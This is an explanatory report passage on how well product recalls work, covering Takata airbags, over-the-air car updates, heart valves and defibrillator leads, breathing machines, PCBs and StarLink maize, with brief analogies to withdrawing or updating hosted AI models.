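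*Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines what influences whether owners get recalled vehicles repaired. It draws on published studies and interviews with 27 organisations. Besides vehicle age and parts availability, it identifies three main influences: how convenient the repair is, how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is, and whether the owner knows about the recall. Some owners wrongly expect to pay, or suspect that the dealer will try to sell them other work. One manufacturer told GAO that completion rates rose by 150% to 350% after state motor vehicle departments sent the notices on their own letterhead. Increases that large are possible only from a low starting rate, so the recall had presumably been going badly.

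NHTSA last studied owners' reasons in 2019, in five focus groups with 189 participants. GAO recommended that NHTSA plan regular research, since changes such as remote repair could change what matters to owners. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in January 2026, although NHTSA had written a plan and nearly finished some first steps. NHTSA also has no data on the age of each repaired car, the owners' incomes or where they live, and no measure of how severe each defect is. Its statistical model uses only the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle and the delay before a remedy. For 61% of 3,297 past recalls, the model's predictions were within ten percentage points of the actual rate.

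Better publicity gets more cars repaired. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) estimates that NHTSA's digital advertising campaign, "Safe Cars Save Lives", led to 20,712 extra repairs per recall in its first four active quarters for defects other than airbags, and more for airbags. That is a large gain for a typical recall, but only about 2% of the cars in a recall of a million.

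### How Takata's inflators fail

An airbag fills with gas from a propellant that burns very quickly inside a metal canister called the inflator. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate, which absorbs moisture. Over years of humidity and repeated heating and cooling, the pressed propellant becomes more porous, so more of its surface burns at once. The gas then forms faster than it can escape into the bag. In the worst cases, the canister bursts and throws metal fragments at the people in the car, even in a minor crash.

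A crash test of a new car could not have revealed the defect, because the propellant had not yet deteriorated. An inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004. Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008, and the first known American deaths followed in 2009. Takata initially blamed faults in particular production batches, so the early recalls covered only cars with inflators from those batches.

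By November 2014 nine carmakers had recalled about 8 million American cars and repaired about 6% of them, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Some recalls applied only to certain regions, and NHTSA demanded that the carmakers extend them nationwide. Takata objected that this could lead to deaths by worsening the shortage of parts. The argument had some merit, since a replacement used in a newer car in a cool state was unavailable for an old one in Florida. NHTSA eventually dealt with the problem by sorting the vehicles into 12 priority groups by age and climate, and gave carmakers a deadline for having parts ready for each group. In May 2016 the recall included cars up to model year 2011 in the hot and humid states but only up to 2004 in the coolest ones. The aim was to recall each car before its propellant became dangerous.

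The recall kept growing while the repairs went on. In 2016, when the recall was about to double in size, Good Morning America reported that 8.1 million of the 28.8 million recalled airbags had been repaired. The later figures below come from Insurance Journal (2017) and, for 2018, from the independent monitor of the recalls, as reported by the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

| Date | Inflators recalled in the US | Still unrepaired | Unrepaired share |
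|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 28.8 million | 20.7 million | 72% |
| September 2017 | 43 million | 25 million | 58% |
| October 2018 | 50 million | 16.7 million | 33% |

Between the first two dates, carmakers replaced about 10 million inflators, yet the backlog grew by more than 4 million. The recall expanded by nearly 10 million more inflators in January 2019. It now covers about 67 million inflators in the United States, and carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide.

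Some of the repairs were only temporary. With too few redesigned parts, some carmakers replaced old Takata inflators with new ones of the same type, which would degrade in the same way. NHTSA urged owners to accept them because a new inflator is much less likely to explode than an old one, and owners would still get a free final repair later. The carmakers had to recall all these replacements by the end of 2019. Owners who had responded promptly to the first recall thus had to visit the dealer twice, and those who ignored the second letter kept an inflator that would also degrade.

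Switching the airbag off would have been quicker, but NHTSA advised against it. Most Takata airbags work as intended, and a disabled airbag gives no protection, so k in the formula would have been too high.

NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and at least 400 people have reportedly been injured. BTW Media (2026) found no authoritative worldwide count. Even in the United States, a death can take years to be counted. NHTSA confirmed the 28th in September 2024, using new information from Honda about a 2018 crash in Alabama (Claims Journal, 2024). In November 2014, four US deaths were known. Some of the other 24 people may have died before then, but most of the known deaths probably came after the defect was public, when a repair could still have prevented them.

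The newest recall shows how much earlier carmakers can act once they understand a defect. According to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026), Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles in November 2026 whose Takata inflators contain a drying agent. All 28 deaths involved inflators without the drying agent. None of the newly recalled inflators has ruptured, but tests and simulations of ageing showed that the propellant could degrade in some vehicles. Since these inflators have not yet hurt anyone, p is close to 1. Toyota expects to have parts by early 2027.

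### The last unrepaired cars

For the Takata recall, carmakers used methods that few had tried before. They contacted owners at least monthly, in several languages and with pictures of the damage, and offered towing, loan cars and repairs at home. Manufacturers had completed almost 80% of the repairs by early 2024, according to GAO. But in 2026 more than 4.8 million vehicles on American roads still had the defective inflators, down from 6 million two years earlier, according to figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX reported in CarDealershipGuy News' *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*. At that pace, the last of these vehicles are more likely to be scrapped than repaired.

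For the most dangerous cars, manufacturers tell owners to stop driving. Ford gave this warning to some owners of 2006 Rangers and offered them towing and loan vehicles, according to NHTSA. In February 2026 FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, extended its warning to all its vehicles with an open Takata recall. About 225,000 of these vehicles remained unrepaired, after more than 6.6 million inflator replacements, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*.

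Some owners do not respond even to repeated attempts to contact them. Honda recalled a 2002 Accord in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to reach its owner before a fatal crash in Kentucky, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Ford sent another owner over a hundred notices, then sent text messages and visited the house. That person's car was among the 3% that Ford had not yet repaired when its inflator killed someone, according to Claims Journal (2022).

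At a completion rate of 97%, the remaining 3% carries more than 3% of the danger, because older cars have owners who are harder to trace and propellant that is more likely to explode. Multiplying by c therefore overstates what the recall achieved. By January 2020 the unrepaired vehicles had an average model year of 2007. Repairing the riskiest groups first offset some of this effect, but probably not all.

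Official counts can also make a recall look more complete than it is. Honda said in 2024 that it had "replaced or accounted for" more than 95% of its recalled inflators. Since 2022, carmakers have been able, with NHTSA's approval, to classify a vehicle separately if its owner has refused the repair or never answered. Such a car counts as accounted for even though someone may still be driving it with the recalled inflator.

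Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, has proposed that states require recall repairs when owners renew a registration, have a car inspected or transfer it. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) reports that he wrote to officials in December 2026. States could then withhold a registration much as a pharmacist can refuse to refill a prescription. The requirement would work best for cars that have changed hands, because manufacturers often cannot find the new owners but states can. Owners might lose the use of their cars while they wait for parts, so states would need an exception for recalls without a remedy.

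That rule would not cover parts that no carmaker supplied. A Chinese-made replacement inflator that NHTSA banned in 2026 had killed 11 people in the United States by September, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). In at least ten of the first twelve known ruptures, someone had installed the inflator after an earlier crash set off the original airbag. Importers probably brought the inflators in illegally. NHTSA has been unable to estimate how many there are, and nobody has the list of affected vehicles that a recall depends on.

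### Whether recalls reduce accidents

Completion rates show how many cars manufacturers have repaired, but not how many injuries the repairs prevented. Bae and Benítez-Silva tried to measure this for the American car market in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011). Their accident data covered different drivers each year, so they could not compare the same person before and after a recall. Instead they grouped drivers by vehicle model and followed each model over time, a method called a synthetic panel.

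They found that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. The effect was larger for recalls classified as hazardous. It was especially strong for accidents with injuries when they looked only at the vehicles more likely to be at fault, and much weaker for accidents that only damaged property. Models whose owners more often had the repair done had fewer accidents in the following years, which is roughly what one would expect if the repairs worked.

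There are other explanations, however. A cluster of accidents can prompt a recall, and such clusters tend to subside on their own. Owners may drive more carefully after an alarming letter. People who take recall notices seriously are probably also more careful drivers, so models with high repair rates would have fewer accidents even if the repairs did nothing.

The estimated effect also seems too large. When NHTSA investigated a national sample of crashes from 2005 to 2007, it attributed the immediate cause to the vehicle in only about 2% of them. If that figure is right, the study's estimate implies that 10% more recalls would eliminate about half of all crashes caused by vehicle faults. Faults also contribute to crashes that investigators attribute to the driver, so recalls could affect more than 2% of crashes, but the estimate still looks high. Recalls probably prevent some accidents,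 but fewer than this study estimates.

Counting accidents would also miss the benefit of the Takata recalls, because a defective inflator can kill a driver who would otherwise have survived a crash, but it does not cause the crash.

### Repairs sent over the air

When the fault is in software, or software can compensate for it, the manufacturer may be able to send an over-the-air update. The car downloads it through a mobile network or Wi-Fi, and the owner has to do little more than allow the installation. This removes most of the obstacles that GAO identified, because nobody has to make an appointment or wait for a part, and the update reaches a second owner as easily as the first. Nearly all connected cars can have the repair within days. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates. A company can act faster only if it keeps the product on its own computers,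 as the provider of a hosted AI model does.

In 2025 manufacturers used over-the-air updates for all or part of the remedy in recalls covering 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of the vehicles recalled that year. In 2024 the total was 6.8 million, including 5.1 million Teslas. It varies widely from year to year because one large Tesla recall can make up most of the total. Most recalls still need a dealer, since an update can't replace a part such as an inflator. NHTSA classes any recall with an over-the-air remedy as high-risk for monitoring, as it does recalls that involve airbags or more than 150,000 light vehicles.

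### Delivering a repair and curing the defect

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA had been investigating crashes in which drivers had stopped paying attention, and concluded that the system did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a recall, and sent out an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks of driver attention.

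In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse some of it. The crashes do not prove that the update failed, since some would happen even with a good remedy. To judge whether the update worked, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it, on similar roads. The completion rate could not show whether it worked, because the rate would be close to 100% whether or not drivers had become more attentive.

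Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has even better access to its cars because it operates the whole fleet. In December 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 of them because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had already updated the fleet in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five incidents that month, after the company had told it that software changes were in place. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo did not have to persuade owners to accept a repair or depend on drivers to stay alert, but it had difficulty writing software that recognised the situation reliably.

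The formula can account for this if the reach, c, is split into two parts. Let d be the share of cars that receive the repair, and e the share of the danger that the repair removes from each repaired car. Then c = d × e. When a dealer fits a sound new part, e is close to 1, so a conventional recall that reaches 70% of cars has a c of about 0.7. An over-the-air update that reaches 99% of cars but removes half of the danger has a c of only about 0.5. It would have to remove at least 71% of the danger to match the conventional recall.

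If a remote update fails, the manufacturer can send another without asking two million people to return to a dealer. This helps only if someone checks whether the first update worked, and the quarterly reports to NHTSA give the number of repairs, not crashes. A bad update can also reach every car before anyone notices, so it is safer to send each update to a small part of the fleet first.

Conventional recalls can fail in this way too. A like-for-like Takata inflator had a high e when new, but its e fell every year after that. In November 2025 Chrysler recalled 320,000 plug-in hybrid Jeeps over a fire risk because an earlier software fix had been ineffective, CollisionWeek reported. Jeeps that had received the first fix would have counted as repaired even though they could still catch fire.

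## Recalling a device inside the body: heart valves and defibrillator leads

Unlike repairing a faulty car, removing a faulty implant may kill the patient. Finding the devices is less of a problem, because implants have serial numbers and most patients see a doctor regularly. The cost of removal, k, matters most. According to the FDA, recalling an implant "does not always mean that the device has to be removed". Often the manufacturer stops selling it and doctors monitor the patients who have one. In this report, that is a withdrawal plus monitoring, even though regulators call it a recall.

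### A heart valve that could break

The Björk-Shiley convexo-concave valve was an artificial heart valve made by Shiley, an American subsidiary of Pfizer. Two metal struts held a disc that tilted open and shut inside a metal ring. One of these, the outlet strut, had two legs welded to the ring. If both legs broke, the disc escaped and the valve stopped working.

Surgeons implanted about 86,000 Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valves, starting in 1978. By the end of 2003, 633 fractures had been reported, or 0.7% of the total, according to Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues (2005), in *Twenty-five-year experience with the Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valve*. About two thirds of fractures were fatal. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Amended Order Approving Amendment and Distribution* (2015) cites roughly 450 fractures and 300 deaths as of 1992.

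The true numbers are probably higher, because a broken valve can look like a heart attack and doctors seldom perform an autopsy. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated in a letter to the FDA, *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994), that at least 1,500 valves had broken, when the FDA had received 386 reports. The letter drew on a Dutch study of 24 valves that surgeons had removed though they showed no sign of a defect. Seven already had one broken leg. That is alarming, but many of these patients had the operation because their valves were high-risk, and nobody knew how soon the other leg would break.

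Shiley knew about the problem by December 1980, when it sent the valve's co-inventor, Viking Björk, a telex quoted by the journalist Ben Hills: "We would prefer you not to publish the data relative to strut fractures." Shiley kept selling the valve until 1986. *Outlet strut fracture of Björk Shiley convexo concave heart valve* (2001) reports that in Britain, valves made between 1981 and 1984 were four times as likely to fracture as earlier ones. If Shiley had stopped sales when it sent the telex, the valves most likely to fracture would not have been implanted.

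By 1986, ending sales could prevent far fewer fractures than it could have earlier. The valve came in two versions, named after the angle to which the disc opened, and only the 60-degree version was sold in the United States. An expert panel later estimated the fracture risk of 60-degree valves welded after April 1984 at zero. If that is right, ending sales in 1986 prevented hardly any fractures of that version, except perhaps in old stock. Withdrawing the valve could help only people who had not yet had the operation, whereas a late drug withdrawal still helps people already taking the drug.

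### Whether to replace a working valve

Patients with an intact valve could have it replaced in another open-heart operation. Roughly speaking, this was worthwhile only if the risk of dying from a fracture over their remaining years was somewhat greater than the risk of dying from the operation, because a patient who died in surgery would lose all of those years, while a fracture might not happen for a decade.

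The expert panel worked out who would gain. A US court had appointed it under the settlement of a lawsuit against Pfizer, to decide which patients the settlement would pay to have their valves replaced. The Supervisory Panel's *2003 Amended Guidelines* (2003) estimate the yearly fracture rate of a 60-degree valve by multiplying a base rate by eight factors:

**fracture rate = 0.094% × size × position × weld date × welder × batch × age × sex × rework**

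Batch is the share of other valves from the same production order that have broken, and rework indicates whether the factory had to repair the valve. The age factor falls by 5.9% for every year after 35.

The panel's example is a 50-year-old man with a 29 mm mitral valve, which sits between the two left chambers of the heart. The factory welded it in 1983, in a batch where 3% of the other valves have broken. Leaving out the factors that equal 1, his fracture rate is 0.094% × 3.99 × 2.51 × 1.88 × 0.40, or about 0.70% a year. The panel put his risk of death or serious lasting injury from the operation at 4.9% and calculated that surgery would lengthen his life if his fracture rate was above 0.66%, so he narrowly qualified.

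We can get nearly the same answer more simply by assuming he would otherwise live another 20 years and counting every fracture and every serious surgical injury as a death.

- **If he has the operation**, he loses 4.9% of 20 years, or 0.98 years on average.
- **If he keeps the valve**, his chance of a fracture over the 20 years is about 8.4%. An early fracture costs him more years than a late one. Adding up the expected loss for each year gives 1.00 years.

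He gains about a week from surgery. He would gain two to three months if he had 25 years ahead of him, but lose about six weeks if he had 15. Surgery looks somewhat better if only deaths are counted on both sides, with a loss of 0.49 years against 0.67 without it. But if poor health doubled his surgical risk, as chronic kidney failure might, he would lose a net of nearly a year of life by having the operation.

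The same valve in other patients gives much clearer answers:

| Patient | Fracture rate per year | Rate above which surgery pays | Surgical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 | 1.77% | 0.39% | 3.6% |
| Man of 50 | 0.70% | 0.66% | 4.9% |
| Woman of 50 | 0.33% | 0.62% | 4.9% |
| Man of 65 | 0.29% | 1.31% | 7.4% |

As patients age, fractures become rarer and surgery more dangerous, so anyone who waits has less and less reason to operate.

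Other analyses also recommended surgery for a minority. The FDA told doctors in *Important Information on Shiley C-C Valve Fractures* (1992) that about 2,200 Americans, a tenth of those with the valve, might be at high enough risk to consider it. In *Age thresholds for prophylactic replacement of Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valves*, Van der Meulen, Steyerberg and colleagues (1993) calculated the age below which an otherwise healthy man would benefit from replacement. For mitral valves it ranged from 27 for a small 60-degree valve to 65 for a large 70-degree one. They assumed that a second valve operation is no more dangerous than the first. If it is more dangerous, the age limits fall considerably.

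Of 135 people known to have had a valve replaced as a precaution, 6.7% died within 90 days, compared with the panel's estimate of about 3% for a healthy 58-year-old at an experienced hospital. The panel had also warned that some patients who qualified for payment should not have the operation.

### What replacing every valve would have done

British patients had the highest fracture rate of any monitored group with 60-degree valves, at 0.17% a year. If that rate continued for 20 years, 1,000 patients would have 34 fractures, about 23 of them fatal. Replacing all 1,000 valves would kill about 30 people at the panel's 3% death rate, or 67 at the rate seen in practice. Even if all the harm still lay ahead and the recall reached everyone, k would be at least 30 ÷ 23, or 1.3, which means the recall would kill more people than the valves.

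This result depends on how many fractures went unrecorded. If Public Citizen was right that the true number was about four times the reported one, fractures would kill about 90 of the 1,000, and replacing all the valves would save lives. However, the panel adjusted its fracture rates for under-reporting and still concluded that the large majority of patients should keep their valves. Assuming a constant rate for 20 years also exaggerates the danger, since fractures become less common with age.

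Dutch doctors largely followed this kind of advice. Van Gorp, Steyerberg and van der Graaf (2004), in *Decision Guidelines for Prophylactic Replacement of Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave Heart Valves*, studied 1,330 patients who were alive in 1992. Only 117 of them could expect to live longer with a new valve. Over the next eight years 11 valves broke, eight of them in patients whom the guidelines had advised against surgery. About 1,200 patients were in that group, and operating on all of them to prevent those eight fractures would have caused about 36 deaths, even at a mortality of 3%.

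A test that could find the valves with one broken leg would have changed the decision, because surgeons could then have operated only on the patients who had them. Researchers tried listening to the valves and X-raying them, but *The Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave Heart Valve Experience* (Harrison, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2013) reports that no method was suitable for large-scale use. In one X-ray programme, seven of the 39 patients later had their valves removed. The X-rays had been wrong about at least four of the seven, and one patient had undergone open-heart surgery to remove an intact valve. By 2015 the panel estimated that only 46 people worldwide would still benefit from a replacement. The court considered even that number too high, since most of the remaining patients were elderly and in poor health.

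### Defibrillator leads that give a warning

An implanted defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerously fast. A wire called a lead connects the device to the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads were unusually thin, which made them popular with doctors. By October 2007, surgeons had implanted about 268,000 of them, including 172,000 in the United States. That month Medtronic stopped selling the leads because they tended to fracture.

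In *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), Medtronic told doctors that it had confirmed 665 fractures and that fractures might have contributed to five deaths. About 90% of the fractures were in the wires that sense the heartbeat and pace the heart. A fracture there can make the device detect a dangerous rhythm that isn't happening and shock a conscious patient, sometimes repeatedly. The other 10% were in the high-voltage wires, where a fracture can prevent a shock the patient needs.

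Medtronic's estimate of the failure rate depended on which data it used. Based on the leads doctors returned, an estimated 0.8% had failed within 30 months, but many failed leads were never returned. Both a follow-up study and data from about 25,000 leads on Medtronic's remote monitoring network put the figure at 2.3%. An older Medtronic lead had a rate of 0.9%. The difference was not yet statistically significant, though the company expected it to become so.

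Leads fail more often as they age. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports failure rates of 2% to 15% at five years and 28% to 40% at eight years, although many of the studies it covers included recalled models with high failure rates.

Medtronic advised against removing working leads except in unusual cases. Tissue grows around a lead over time, and pulling it out can tear a vein or the heart. In an attachment to the letter, Medtronic (2007) compared a 1.4% to 7.3% risk of major complications from removal with the five deaths (0.0018% of implanted leads). That comparison is misleading because the complications include non-fatal ones, while the other figure includes only deaths, and only those that had already happened, when most of the leads had years of use ahead.

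A fairer comparison still mostly supports the advice. Five deaths among 665 confirmed fractures is less than 1%. If 40% of the leads eventually failed and the same share of failures were fatal, about 0.3% of patients would die. The death rate from removal was about the same at one experienced centre, where *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reports one death in 308 Fidelis extractions. Both figures rest on very few deaths, and fractures may have caused others that nobody recognised. But removal also causes non-fatal injuries. The same review cites a series of Fidelis extractions by Parkash and colleagues in which 8.1% of patients had major complications, including one death. It also warns that published results may understate the danger of removal, because most come from leads that had been implanted for much less time than the recalled ones have now.

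A failing lead often gives a warning, because its electrical resistance usually changes when a wire breaks, and the defibrillator can measure this. Medtronic asked doctors to switch on an alert for such changes, and to make the device wait for more fast heartbeats before giving a shock. If a lead then failed, the doctor could remove it or leave it in place and add a new one. Patients could therefore put off surgery and its risks until they knew they needed it, and most might never need it. A patient with a Björk-Shiley valve had no such option, because the first sign of trouble was usually the fracture itself.

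### Losing a treatment while waiting for a replacement

Removing a device can have drawbacks for patients even when it doesn't require surgery. In June 2021 Philips recalled about 5 million breathing machines, mostly used by people with sleep apnoea, whose airways collapse while they sleep. Foam inside the machines could break down, and users might inhale particles or gases that could cause cancer. According to *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*, about 1,300 users complained in 2020. Eleven needed treatment, for symptoms such as headaches and coughs, but none went to hospital or died.

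Anyone who stopped using a recalled breathing machine before a replacement arrived went without treatment for a condition that can lead to serious illness. The right choice therefore depended on how ill the user was and how long the wait would be. Simple machines were easy to swap for another brand, but doctors generally considered some of the more complex ones not interchangeable, according to *Switch of Nocturnal Non-Invasive Positive Pressure Ventilation (NPPV) in Obstructive Sleep Apnea*. For severely ill users with no substitute, continuing with the faulty machine for a while could be safer. A manufacturer can do little about the danger of heart surgery, but it can reduce the risk of interrupted treatment by having replacements ready before it tells people to stop using a machine. Similarly, the developer of an AI model that staff rely on can reduce the risk of withdrawing it by having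 a replacement ready first.

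## Products that persist or reproduce after a ban: PCBs and StarLink maize

Ending sales is enough when the units already in use are soon used up, as tablets are. Some products last for decades, so people remain exposed long after the last sale. Others can reproduce, so their number can keep growing after sales end. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals, still required much work after they were banned because they persist. StarLink, a genetically modified maize, could reproduce, yet it had almost vanished from the American food supply about six years after sales ended.

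### Why PCBs outlast their ban

PCBs are mostly oily liquids that barely conduct electricity and are hard to set alight. Manufacturers used them mainly as insulating fluid in transformers and capacitors, to reduce the risk of explosion, but also added them to paints, sealants, inks and carbonless copy paper. Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Persistent Problem*, put total production between 1930 and 1993 at more than 1.3 million tonnes, over half of it made by the American company Monsanto. At least 114 countries used PCBs.

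The stability that made PCBs useful also makes them hard to get rid of. Their carbon-chlorine bonds resist heat, acids and most bacteria. PCBs dissolve in fat but hardly at all in water, so animals store them instead of excreting them. A fish retains much of the PCBs in the thousands of small animals it eats, and a seal retains much of what was in the fish, so the concentration rises at each step. Researchers have linked exposure in the womb to learning and behavioural problems in children.

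Monsanto recognised that PCBs were toxic soon after large-scale production began in the 1930s, according to Melymuk and colleagues, but clear evidence that they had spread through the environment came only in the 1960s and 1970s. Congress passed a law against them in 1976, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned their manufacture in 1979. Owners could keep using PCBs in sealed equipment such as transformers, which can run for decades. Replacing all this equipment at once would have been costly and might have interrupted electricity supplies, but the exemption left later governments with a large stock of PCBs to deal with.

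### How much is left

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived pollutants that took effect in 2004, bans the production of PCBs. Under the treaty, countries should stop using equipment that contains PCBs by 2025. By 2028 they should be safely managing PCB liquids and contaminated equipment, usually by burning them at high temperature. As Harte (2025) explains in *PCBs elimination goals under the scope of the Stockholm Convention*, the treaty calls for "determined efforts" towards both goals, so a country that tries and fails has not necessarily broken the treaty.

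By then, dilution and careless handling had turned 1.3 million tonnes of pure PCBs into about 17 million tonnes of contaminated oil, equipment and waste. By 2016 countries had eliminated 17% of this, at roughly 200,000 tonnes a year. Melymuk and colleagues report that over 10 million tonnes remain. Destroying 10 million tonnes at the earlier rate would take 50 years. To meet the 2028 target, countries would have had to eliminate the waste about five times as fast from 2016 onwards.

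Most countries will miss the dates. Environmental Health News' *PCB pollution* reports that 13% of the treaty's 185 parties had achieved the goal and 30% at best were on track. In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers the treaty's meetings, still gave the 30% figure and wrote that the goals "seem out of reach". The next global progress report is due in 2027, according to UNITAR's *Making visible the legacy of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)*.

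Czechia and the Canadian province of Ontario each cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99% in about ten years under binding rules. The European Union had set a 2010 deadline for the more heavily contaminated material. The United States, which signed the Stockholm Convention but never ratified it, reduced its stock by only about 3% after 2006. That estimate relies on a register of transformers, and owners who scrap a transformer do not have to remove it from the register, so the true decline may be larger. Most of the remaining PCBs worldwide are in countries that lack the means to destroy them safely.

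The inventories also leave out most of the PCBs in paint and sealants, which made up roughly a quarter of all use. Owners seldom know they have them. Germany, one of the few countries with an estimate, had about 12,000 tonnes in such uses in 2013, of which 7 to 12 tonnes, or at most 0.1%, escaped each year. At that rate, nearly all of it will still be in place when the buildings are demolished. Much of the future harm can therefore still be prevented, but only if demolition crews know which rubble to treat as hazardous.

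Even a perfect recall could not retrieve all PCBs, because 20% to 35% of them have already escaped into the environment. Concentrations in air, water and short-lived animals fell quickly after the controls of the 1970s and early 1980s, but Melymuk and colleagues note that the decline has slowed. The early fall probably came from stopping the largest releases, while the old stock continues to leak. Long-lived predators have benefited least. Some 40 years after major production ended, PCBs may still wipe out more than half of the world's killer whale populations.

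Newer persistent chemicals will be harder to collect than PCBs, most of which were in large pieces of equipment with an identifiable owner. At the 2025 meeting, South Korea, with the European Union's support, asked for more time to use firefighting foams containing PFOA, a persistent chemical that the treaty is meant to eliminate. The foam already in tanks had proved difficult to replace.

### Asbestos and CFCs

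Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in insulation and fireproofing, also stays in buildings for decades, but many of the deaths after a ban result from exposure before it. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs caused by asbestos, usually appears 30 to 50 years after exposure. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and more than 2,000 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma there two decades later. Most had breathed in the fibres before the ban, so removing all the asbestos in 1999 would not have saved them, and their deaths are not part of the preventable share, p. The asbestos still in schools and houses can cause preventable harm to anyone who drills into it. But removal also releases fibres, so the usual advice is to leave material in good condition where it is, as doctors did with most of the suspect heart valves.

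CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and the rest of the world by 2010. Manufacturers had workable substitutes, so giving up CFCs cost little, and most countries complied. Nobody could recall the gas already in the air, but the ban still works because sunlight high in the atmosphere slowly destroys it. CFC-11, one of the main types, lasts about 50 years on average, so a share of e^(−t/50) remains after t years, which is 55% after 30 years and 14% after a century. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world around 2040, and over Antarctica around 2066. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

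### A crop approved only for animals

A gene from a soil bacterium made StarLink maize produce Cry9C, a protein poisonous to the European corn borer and some other insects. Cry9C broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid and withstood heat, as many food allergens do. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) explains that no test can settle whether an unfamiliar protein will cause allergies. Because of this uncertainty, EPA licensed StarLink in 1998 only for domestic animal feed and industrial uses such as fuel. It required the developer, which later became part of Aventis CropScience, to keep all of the grain out of human food.

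Farmers planted 9,018 acres of StarLink in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000, its last year, when it made up only 0.43% of American maize. On 18 September 2000 the Washington Post reported that a laboratory had found traces of it in taco shells.

StarLink spread partly through pollen, which wind carries from field to field. StarLink plants fertilised ordinary maize nearby, and the resulting kernels carried the new gene. Growers had to keep maize grown within 660 feet of StarLink out of food, but some of that land belonged to their neighbours. According to the company's own report on the clean-up, Gadsby's *StarLink Corn Containment Program* (2001), Aventis later identified 2,079 such neighbours, as well as 502 farmers who had planted other varieties whose seed already seemed to contain some Cry9C.

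Shared grain handling spread StarLink much further. Farmers deliver maize to elevators, storage facilities that combine grain from many farms before it goes to mills, feedlots and ports. According to Lin, Price and Allen's *StarLink* (2002), some elevators did not know they were receiving the variety. Many farmers did not know about the restrictions, according to press reports cited in Carter and Smith's *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (2006). In January 2000, eight months before anyone found StarLink in food, Aventis sent EPA a survey showing that some of it had gone to the wrong buyers.

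No one tested the 1999 harvest for StarLink as it passed through this system. StarLink fields produced about 37.5 million bushels that year. By March 2001, elevators had found traces of StarLink in about 437 million bushels, which Gadsby attributes mostly to the 1999 crop. As with PCBs, mixing had produced more than ten times as much contaminated material as there was original product.

EPA had relied on farmers and grain handlers to keep two nearly identical products apart. In March 2001 the agency announced that it would no longer approve biotechnology products for animal feed alone, according to BioCentury's *USDA to purchase StarLink-contaminated seed*.

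### Taking back food, grain and seed

Food companies recalled nearly 300 products, including more than 80 kinds of taco shell and more than 70 kinds of corn chip. They recalled many of these as a precaution, although nobody had found StarLink in them. On 29 September 2000 Aventis and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agreed on a scheme to buy back the grain. Farmers received 25 cents a bushel above the local price if they fed it to their own animals or sold it to feed buyers or the government. From January 2001 Aventis also compensated grain elevators.

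Aventis reported in April 2001 that it had located over 99% of the grain grown from StarLink seed in 2000, helped by farmers' financial incentive to come forward. That figure excludes the 1999 harvest, and about 70% of all American maize from that year had already been eaten or processed by January 2001. Aventis also counted grain as located before anyone had disposed of it. About 2.5 million bushels from the 2000 crop had gone to elevators that might pass them on for other uses, and the company was still checking what had happened there.

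Elevators and mills relied on cheap test strips from Aventis to find grain mixed with StarLink. Under the official procedure, inspectors tested three samples of 800 kernels each and rejected the load if they detected a single StarLink kernel. By the same calculation as for drug trials, a load in which 0.1% of the kernels are StarLink still has about a 9% chance of passing. A ship's cargo at that level could contain millions of StarLink kernels. Lin and colleagues therefore considered it virtually impossible to keep grain completely free of StarLink, which is what food companies and Japanese buyers were asking for.

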